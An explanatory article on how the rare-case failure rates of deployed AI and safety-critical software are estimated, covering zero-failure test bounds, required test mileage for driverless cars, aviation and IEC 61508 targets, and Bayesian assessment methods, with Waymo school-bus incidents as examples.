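# Estimating how often deployed AI fails in rare safety-critical cases

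## What a residual failure rate is

An automated system's residual failure rate is how often it still fails in use after its makers have fixed the faults they know about. Engineers express it per case, such as one missed tumour in 10,000 scans, or per unit of use, such as one crash in a million miles. The idea belongs to software reliability engineering, whose measures also appear in the standards for nuclear reactor protection systems. It matters most for systems that handle nearly everything correctly, because their few failures determine how much harm they do and whether they can work unsupervised.

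*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the definition of reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. A failure rate therefore means little without a definition of failure, a way to count use, and a specified environment.

### Failures, demands and exposure

A system fails when it does not provide the service its users require under the stated conditions, as when a smoke alarm does not sound during a fire. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates the failure from the procedure for recognising it, which testers call the oracle. The oracle is simple for a smoke alarm but not for a chatbot that answers people in distress. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025),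 expert clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Disagreement on that scale can easily make it impossible to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand.

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly. For example, each fire is a demand on a smoke alarm. With software, the tester can often choose what counts as one demand. For a customer-service chatbot, it could be each message or each billing dispute, which can take many messages. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with teams of language models, defines a demand as one complete input to the workflow, however many models handle it.

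Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, in miles, hours or demands. A smoke alarm can give a false alarm at any time, so false alarms are better counted per year installed than per fire. The choice of unit changes the number even when the system stays the same. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxies. The safety budget allows 4 missed warnings in 10,000 flights. The calculation assumes a four-hour flight that passes two such signs on average, so the image-recognition part is allowed 2 misses in 10,000 signs.

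Severity is how bad the consequences of a failure are. Missing a fire is more severe than raising a false alarm, because it can kill people rather than just ruin a night's sleep. In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on severity. Pai explains that a fault that slightly adds to the crew's workload may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the US target for a catastrophic error as one in a billion flight hours.

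"Residual" means what remains after repair, and a repair can be less complete than it looks. In August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, released software that changed how its cars predicted the movements of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then drove on because the software wrongly treated them as blocking the bus. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records no collisions and a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. A year later the regulator opened a new inquiry. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations. Calculating a failure rate would also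 require the number of stopped school buses the cars had encountered.

### Where the system works and what it meets

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is permitted to work. An instruction not to install a smoke alarm in a steamy bathroom limits its operating domain. For a driverless taxi, the limits may be certain streets, hours and weather. The driving industry calls this the "operational design domain".

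Within those limits, some cases come up far more often than others. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the cases that arise in real use. A smoke alarm in a household that fries dinner every evening has a different profile from the same model in a household that seldom cooks, so the two households can get very different numbers of false alarms. The failure rate per demand is the sum of the probabilities of all the cases on which the system fails.

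This also explains how a fixed program can have a failure probability. Given the same input in the same state, it either always fails or never does. The probability comes from chance in which input arrives next and from the tester not knowing which inputs cause failure. With language models, rewording a request can also change the result. Zhao cites an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, now an old model, in which changing the prompt format without changing the meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A profile for a language model therefore has to cover how people phrase their requests as well as what they ask.

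Most operational profiles have a rare-case tail, which consists of many kinds of case that are each uncommon but together make up a meaningful share of use. For a smoke alarm, the tail includes a smouldering phone battery, a candle under a shelf and a spider in the sensor. Suppose there are 10,000 such kinds, and each occurs once in ten million demands. Together they account for one demand in 1,000, but fixing any one kind removes only a ten-thousandth of the tail.

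Driverless-car engineers had talked about this "long tail" for years when *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) said that nobody had defined it. The safety engineer Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares it to a lottery in which a million tickets will probably not include a single top prize, though top prizes exist. His team once found a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction sites. However, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a system may cope well with a rare case that never came up in development. Somebody still has to estimate how much the rare cases add to the remaining risk, with few or no examples to go on.

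### Handing cases over

Many systems defer some cases, which means they pass them to a human or a fallback instead of deciding them automatically. A supermarket self-checkout defers when it calls an attendant to approve a bottle of wine. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without deferring. If 95 out of 100 shoppers pay without an attendant, the checkout's coverage is 95%.

A failure rate should be reported with coverage, the share of cases the system handles itself, because a system that hands over all its hard cases will look good on the ones it keeps. Handing a case over doesn't guarantee a right answer either. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated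 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators. Whether to attribute that failure to the car, the assistant or the whole service depends on whose failure rate one wants to know. When human help works, it can keep the machine's own failures out of the count.

### Counting small numbers

Engineers often state high reliability in nines, where each additional nine means a tenfold lower failure rate. A smoke alarm that misses one fire in 100 has two nines, and one that misses one in 1,000 has three, or 99.9% success.

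Even a low failure rate produces many failures when a system is heavily used. A system that handles a million cases a day and is right 99.9% of the time fails about 1,000 times a day. At 99.99% it fails about 100 times a day, and at 99.9999% about once. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). If each person asked one question and 99.9% of the answers were right, a figure assumed here for illustration, more than 40,000 people a day would get a wrong answer.

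Two standard models connect a failure rate with the number of failures to expect. The binomial model treats each demand as the toss of a heavily weighted coin. The system fails with the same small probability p each time, and no toss affects another. In the million-case example the model predicts a daily count that seldom strays outside 940 to 1,060. The Poisson model does the same work for continuous use, where a failure can come at any mile or hour and the average rate stays constant. For rare failures the two nearly coincide, and the chance of seeing none at all is

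P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

where e is about 2.718 and np is the expected number of failures. For driving, the failure rate per mile times the number of miles takes the place of np.

At p = 0.001, a tester who tries 100 cases has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. With 1,000 cases the chance is still 37%, so more than one tester in three would see no failures from a system that fails 1,000 times a day in service. The chance drops below 1% only at about 5,000 cases. Solving the same formula for p gives the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with a test in which nothing failed.

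The models hold only under conditions that testers can easily violate. The test cases must come from the operational profile, the outcomes must be independent of one another, and the system must not change during testing. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) relies on independence to derive the binomial model for image classifiers. Independence is doubtful in road testing, since neighbouring miles share the same weather and traffic. Zhao warns that 2,000 linked observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones, so a calculation that assumes independence overstates the certainty of its result.

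### Benchmark error, robustness and risk

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its error rate equals the failure rate in use only if the tasks match the operational profile, and many benchmarks deliberately use tasks that don't. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad replies. The model complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of them. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests, here 9%, do not represent ordinary traffic, where about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking.

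Even a test without hard cases can mislead if its mix of cases differs from the mix in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the cat and dog results by the real ratio.

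Worst-case robustness is a separate property, which concerns whether any failing input exists, however unlikely. Wiesbrock's example is an image classifier that mistakes a picture of a panda for a gibbon. Such counterexamples can probably always be found, yet a user may be content with one error in 10,000. Conventional software can also contain faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A failing input matters much more when an attacker is looking for it, because an attacker who finds it can submit it every time, even if it would otherwise occur only once in a billion inputs.

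Risk combines the failure rate with the harm each failure does. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a small share of catastrophic outcomes among mostly harmless ones.

Two hypothetical camera systems for cars each judge a million street scenes and get 99.9% of them right, so each makes 1,000 errors. The first fails on a random tenth of its 10,000 blurred scenes. The second handles blur perfectly but misses every child in a costume, and 1,000 of its scenes have such a child in front of the car. If one blurred scene in 100 has a person in the car's path, the first system misses about ten people and the second misses 1,000 children. If the next image is equally blurred and the errors are independent, the first system misses only about one of those people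 in both images. The second still misses all 1,000 children, however many images the camera takes.

Business Insider's *Google taught its driverless cars to recognize children in Halloween costumes* reported that in 2015 Google asked children in costume to stand around its parked cars so that the software could practise recognising them. Halloween scenes are few, but Autoblog's *Halloween provides teachable moments for self-driving cars* (2015) reported that almost 30 pedestrians died on an average 31 October in the United States, nearly three times the usual daily number.

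A pedestrian's clothing can cause automatic brakes already on sale to fail. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three cars at night towards a mannequin crossing the road. When the mannequin wore reflective strips, which should make a person easier to see, the automatic brakes of the Honda and the Mazda did not slow the car at all. Both cars did badly overall, hitting the mannequin in 84% and 88% of trials. The Subaru stopped in all but one of its trials.

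Operators can work around a consistent failure more easily than a random one. Once an operator knows that the cameras fail on people in costumes, it can narrow the operating domain by keeping the cars off the road on Halloween. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. But the operator has to find the pattern before the failure hurts someone, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal that the pattern exists.

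Anyone judging such a system needs to know how to sample cases that very rarely occur, whether a test of practical length can put an upper bound on the failure rate, and how fast that rate falls as engineers find and fix failures.

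## What a test without failures can prove

A test without failures cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates. If each demand fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n demands is about e^(−np).

### Deriving the zero-failure bound

Suppose a system handles all n demands of a test correctly. A high failure rate would make that result very unlikely. The tester looks for the value of p at which the chance of a clean test drops to 5%:

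e^(−np) = 0.05

np = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles n demands without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many demands.

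A higher confidence level raises the constant. At 99% the constant is ln 100, or about 4.6, so the same claim of one in 1,000 takes 4,600 demands. At 50% the claim takes about 700. The confidence level describes how reliably the test catches systems that fail more often than the bound, not the probability that this particular system meets it. That probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

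Systems that meet the target can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the target is one failure in 1,000 demands and the test has 3,000 demands, a system that fails once in 2,000 demands has half the allowed failure rate but only a 22% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, a system's failure rate must be about one-thirteenth of the target.

If one failure does occur, the tester asks which rate would make one failure or none improbable. The same reasoning covers two failures:

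One failure: e^(−np)(1 + np) = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.7/n

Two failures: e^(−np)(1 + np + (np)²/2) = 0.05, so p ≈ 6.3/n

To support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, a test needs about 4,700 demands if the system fails once and about 6,300 if it fails twice.

The tester must choose the length of the test in advance, because an ordinary confidence bound no longer holds if the results influence when the test stops, as Ray and Thakkar explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Suppose a tester plans 3,000 demands but extends the test to 4,700 if one fails, hoping for no more failures. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Allowing another extension after a second failure raises the chance to about 9%. Ray and Thakkar use a wider bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops, but it requires a somewhat longer test.

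### How far a test fleet would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND. Their benchmark was the American traffic death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

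Driving that distance without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. The table gives their results at 95% confidence, with the time 100 cars would need.

| Benchmark, per 100 million miles | Show that the rate is no higher, with no failures | Measure the rate to within 20% | Show a rate 20% below that of human drivers |
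|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The larger distances are needed because the tester has to count many failures. When x failures occur, chance shifts the count by roughly the square root of x, so the relative error at 95% confidence is 1.96/√x. Reducing that error to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate.

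Showing an improvement is harder because the tester must distinguish two similar rates. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and cars that are 20% safer about 99. A test of that length has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and a test of 5 billion miles has a 50% chance. If the cars were only 5% safer, an 80% chance of detection would require 215 billion miles.

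The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It was 1.19 in 2024 and an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The regulator's estimate for the first three months of 2026 was 0.99, which would raise the required 275 million miles to about 303 million.

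Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish that the cars were safe by test-driving them before release. The fleet of 100 cars they assumed was larger than any they knew of in 2016. Waymo's recall of late 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles. At the same pace, a fleet of that size would drive 275 million miles in about five months but would need about 17 years to drive 11 billion. These cars carry passengers while they accumulate miles, so the public bears the risk.

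### Ten billion hours of flight software

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, had already made a similar argument about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when each one fails. If the system is allowed a 10^-9 (one in a billion) probability of failing during a 10-hour mission, its mean time to failure must be about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

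Those 114 years are only the expected wait for one failure. To demonstrate the target at 95% confidence, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant flight systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Engineers have tried to avoid such tests by combining several less reliable programs. Three teams each write a program to the same specification, and the aircraft acts on the majority output, so the system fails only when at least two programs are wrong on the same execution. If each program fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions. A tester could check each program's rate with three million executions without a failure.

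However, separate teams often make the same mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A test without joint failures doesn't establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the failures were independent, there would be about three joint failures in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million hours, joint failures would be over 300 times as frequent as calculated, but a century of testing would probably reveal none. The same problem arises when several language models vote on an answer.

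Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in service and that engineers can test quickly. The expected time to the first failure in testing is approximately

(test time per input × inputs per mission) / permitted failure probability per mission

For the same 10-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs 31.7 years, one that receives an input a day needs 1.32 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually do more computing on each input. The tester must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

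An AI task fits the exception if a test can run through separate demands much faster than they arrive in service and the answers are easy to check. Consider a model that decides whether to shut down a chemical plant, faces one emergency a year and is allowed to miss at most one in 10,000. At one minute per simulated emergency, a tester could run the necessary 30,000 in three weeks. The result would depend on how well the simulated emergencies represented those the plant would face.

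This kind of test is less practical for a model that reads medical scans, because a radiologist must check each result. If a hospital will accept one serious error in 10,000 scans, the test needs about 30,000 scans. A model that takes a second per scan can finish them in about eight hours, but a radiologist who spends five minutes checking each one would need 2,500 hours. Testing a chatbot that answers people in distress is slow for the same reason. The model replies in seconds, but clinicians must then judge each reply and may disagree.

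This kind of test suits writing computer-checkable mathematical proofs very well, because software can check each proof without an expert. But the operator can run the same software after deployment and reject every invalid proof, so the model's own failure rate matters less. The test suits driving badly because a car makes decisions continuously, and testing quickly requires a simulator whose traffic and sensors behave like real ones.

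### Safety targets and the claims that tests support

The aviation target of 10^-9 per hour is derived from an overall accident limit, not from what anyone could test. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours, so if about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours. European rules call such a condition "extremely improbable", according to the training firm Sofema Aviation (2024). They call a condition "extremely remote" if it occurs between once in a billion and once in 10 million hours, and "remote" if it occurs between once in 10 million and once in 100,000 hours.

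Industrial plants follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety functions such as emergency shutdown. It defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with separate failure limits for functions that act on demand and functions that run continuously. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) calculated how much failure-free experience is needed to show that each limit is met. These are their figures at 95% confidence.

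| Level | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Engineers can often simulate 30,000 demands, but a single copy would take about 34,000 years to run for 300 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 recommends development methods rather than requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of the target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

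In 1993, the aviation software guidelines, DO-178B, set no numerical limit on software errors because their drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this position that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. As they read it, regulators demanded a very low failure probability, accepted that nobody could prove it, and then certified the software by another, insufficient method. Good development practice makes failures less likely, but a regulator cannot infer from it whether the failure rate is 10^-5 or 10^-9.

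Littlewood and Strigini argued that better statistics could not close the gap because the evidence is missing. If we start out knowing almost nothing about a system's failure rate, a simple calculation shows that after running for some period without failure, it has only an even chance of surviving as long again. They suggested designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it being extremely reliable, for example by adding separate safety mechanisms. The British nuclear industry already had a similar guideline, under which safety analyses could never assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands.

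The software-based primary protection system at England's Sizewell B nuclear power station was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, according to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000). The system had about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Assessors had extensive tests and code analysis, but the tests did not represent the demands the plant would make. They agreed that the evidence supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found this sufficient. After licensing, engineers ran a representative test of about 46,000 demands, the number that must pass without a failure to support the original target at 99% confidence.

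Other authors later credited Littlewood and Strigini with a universal limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5. Littlewood and Strigini reply in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that they never set one and that a single limit for all systems would be absurd. Much stronger evidence is possible for a few lines of code in a reactor protection system than for an air traffic control network. They were dismayed that requirements had become stricter faster than the means of checking them had improved. Sizewell B's protection system as a whole had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the requirement for a proposed British reactor was now one in a billion.

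A system can be much better than anyone can show in advance. Littlewood cites airliners whose service records later supported the claims made for them. But he also cites the loss of the Ariane V rocket, whose engineers were no less competent than those who built the airliners.

### What the bound takes for granted

The bound assumes independent demands, an unchanged system and test cases from the operational profile. It also assumes that the tester notices every failure.

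Independence is easiest to defend when a system starts afresh for each demand, as many nuclear protection systems do. Software that runs continuously can carry the effects of one input into the next. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who has logged 100 million failure-free hours of an operating system and wants to count them all. They argue that each trial should be a whole run, from start-up to shut-down, including every input in between. That leaves far fewer trials, and hardly any sequence of inputs will recur exactly.

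Chatbot conversations raise a similar problem. The 3,000 messages in a test might come from only 100 conversations. If conversations that start well nearly always continue well, the test contains little more than 100 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. The RAND benchmark has a milder form of this problem, because it counts deaths and one crash can kill several people.

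After any change to the system, the earlier evidence may no longer count. Littlewood cautiously treats a program as new after each fix and counts only the failure-free use since then. A fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and other updates can add faults too, as Waymo's did in August 2025. Extrapolating from the improvement after earlier fixes cannot rule out new faults, and Butler and Finelli found that it also would not shorten the test nearly enough.

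Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate a developer can claim. Suppose 10,000 copies of a program run day and night, and the developer replaces the program every month. Each version accumulates about 7.3 million hours. Even if no version ever fails, the upper bound on the current version's failure rate is at best one failure in about 2.4 million hours. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to argue that the new version behaves like the old one.

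Ladkin and Littlewood require the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs, to be exactly the same in future use as in the test. They give the example of software that stops doing its safety job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records of normal use contain no such combination, but a new customer's equipment might produce it now and then. The software would then fail repeatedly despite a perfect record under almost identical conditions.

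The test demands need not match those in service exactly if the tester can limit the difference. Suppose the test left out the kinds of demand that make up a share q of those in service, and the rest match the test. Even if the system fails on every demand of the untested kinds, the upper bound on its failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n + q. With 3,000 such tests and 0.5% of service demands untested, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. For a target of one failure in a million demands, however, the tester would have to know that untested kinds made up less than one in a million of the demands in service.

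People may also be wrong about which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of failure-free use in places with a good signal would not have revealed the dependence.

Sometimes nobody can specify the profile. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempts certain emergency equipment, including cabin lighting, from its general probability requirement because so many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation. The FAA instead requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations for this equipment, according to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

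Missed failures weaken the bound. If the tester notices only half of all failures, n apparently clean results support a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. In general the bound is 3/(dn), where d is the share of failures the tester notices. Estimating d requires a collection of known failures, and a very reliable system produces few. False alarms add work, because people have to check each one in case it is a real failure. An automatic grader that wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000 produces about 3,000 false alarms in a test of three million answers.

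Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then about the simulator and the procedure for judging its results. A billion simulated demands cannot support a claim of one failure in 100 million demands if the procedure misses a whole class of failures.

### Proving part of a program and testing the rest

If engineers can examine the code, they may be able to prove that it handles most inputs correctly and test only the remainder. Ray and Thakkar show how much this can save. Let w be the probability that a demand falls in the unproved part. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate within that part. To keep it below a target T at 95% confidence, the tester needs

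n = 3w/T

failure-free runs, all of them drawn from the unproved part. With a target of one in a billion and no proof, w is 1 and the test takes three billion runs. If the proof covers all but a thousandth of demands, three million are enough. If it covers all but a millionth, the number falls to 3,000. When w is smaller than the target, no runs are necessary.

In Ray and Thakkar's worked example, a safety monitor receives a whole number that is usually small. The monitor can fail only if the number is at least 50, which happens on about one input in 176, and a second condition holds that is too complicated for automatic reasoning. Random testing would waste almost every run on small numbers. Their program, DiSE, first uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to prove that all numbers below 50 are safe. DiSE then draws test inputs only from 50 upwards.

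On one program with rare failures, DiSE reached a decision about the failure rate after about 520 runs, while ordinary sampling had not reached one after 200,000. But on 126 standard benchmark programs, DiSE gave the tighter result on 64 and ordinary sampling on 62. DiSE helps most when failures are rare and confined to a small, identifiable part of the input space.

The calculation also requires the exact operational profile, because the profile determines w. DiSE currently handles programs that use simple whole-number arithmetic and always give the same output for the same input. Ray and Thakkar excluded 158 of their initial 601 benchmark programs for using features such as floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent decimals. Neural networks normally calculate with floating-point numbers, so DiSE cannot yet prove much about the inside of a language model or an image classifier.

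A developer may still be able to prove something about the ordinary code around the model. Suppose a model proposes drug doses for an infusion pump and a short program rejects any dose above a fixed maximum. Proving that the program works rules out larger doses, whatever the model proposes. Testing then has to establish how often the model chooses a wrong dose within the limit.

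## What evidence from outside the test can add

A failure-free test is more convincing when the system was probably reliable to begin with. Suppose two kinds of company make software for reading scans. Careful companies' programs fail once in 100,000 scans, and careless companies' programs fail once in 1,000. About 97% of the careful companies' programs would pass a test of 3,000 scans without a failure, and so would 5% of the careless companies' programs. If nine programs in ten come from careful companies, a program that passes has a 0.6% chance of coming from a careless one. If only one in ten does, the chance is 32%. The zero-failure bound is one in 1,000 in both cases, because it depends only on the test result.

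Bayesian inference combines the test results with what the assessor knew beforehand. The assessor starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities they assign before the test, and updates it with the results to get the posterior. The posterior gives the probability that this particular system meets its target.

### Priors chosen for convenience

A failure rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a complete prior is a curve over that range. Nobody has evidence for every part of the curve, and assessors often pick a standard shape that keeps the algebra simple. The choice of shape can determine the estimate if the test produces no failures, though it has little effect if the test produces many.

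Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. For comparison with their own method, they fit a beta distribution, a common choice for unknown probabilities, to that belief alone. The fitted distribution also implies 61% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands, which the assessor never claimed. With this prior, about 1,200 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, whereas the classical calculation requires 30,000.

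Even priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. On RAND's question of whether driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 275 million miles without a death, the same as the classical method. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to very low rates and requires only about 176 million.

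### Finding the least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to the RAND question. The claim is that the cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor states two beliefs:

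- There is a 90% chance that the developer has met an engineering target 100 times stricter, 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles.
- The rate cannot be lower than one death in 10^15 miles, since a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

The next step is to place the remaining 10% where it most weakens the case for the claim. Rates between the engineering target and the claimed limit would make the claim true, so the 10% must go above the limit. A rate far above the limit would probably have caused a death during the test, so the least favourable place is just above the limit, where a car that exceeds it is most likely to finish the test without a death.

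The 90% can lie anywhere between the floor and the engineering target. The least favourable place is exactly at the target, because a car with a lower rate would be even more likely to complete the test without a death. The worst prior thus consists of only two possible rates, and the odds that the claim is true after n miles without a death are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

where θ is the prior confidence, ε the engineering target and p the claimed limit. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

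n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

With θ at 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and the test only has to raise them by a factor of 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical requirement. With θ at 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the test takes 476 million miles. The table also includes results for a prior confidence of 50% and the mileage needed if one death occurs, both calculated from Zhao and colleagues' formulas.

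| Method | Miles with no deaths | Miles with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 50% prior confidence | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

A single death raises the required mileage so much because it changes the least favourable prior. A car that kills once in 10^15 miles would almost certainly not have killed anyone yet, so the death counts most heavily against the claim if the 90% sits at the floor. The floor made no difference before the death, but now raising it to one death in 10^12 miles cuts the requirement from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. With no floor, no amount of further driving would restore the assessor's confidence.

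The assessor cannot use this method to claim a rate below the engineering target, however long the test, because the stated beliefs include nothing about lower rates. The least favourable prior also depends on the claim. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected death rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that substituting one for the other makes the result too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) concludes that an assessment is conservative only relative to a particular claim, model and body of evidence.

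### Extending use in stages

Operators usually start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong, rather than waiting for proof that a system will be safe for its whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far each safe period justifies the next. They consider the probability of completing a stated amount of further use without a mishap, which is a more modest claim than a very low failure rate.

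In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the design has no dangerous fault. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far but frequent enough to show up in the next period. The answer depends on how long the next period is compared with past operation. The table shows how much prior confidence in a fault-free design the assessor needs.

| Next period, as a multiple of past operation | For 95% confidence of no mishap | For 99% confidence |
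|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who gives the design a 50% chance of being fault-free can therefore extend operation by a fifth at a time. For a period 100 times as long as the past one, the assessor must have been about 95% confident from the start that the design was fault-free, because safe operation so far adds almost nothing.

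A growing fleet uses up the permitted exposure faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles work in a restricted site for two years without a mishap, and the assessor is 92% confident that they have no dangerous fault. That record supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, they last at least 15.4 months.

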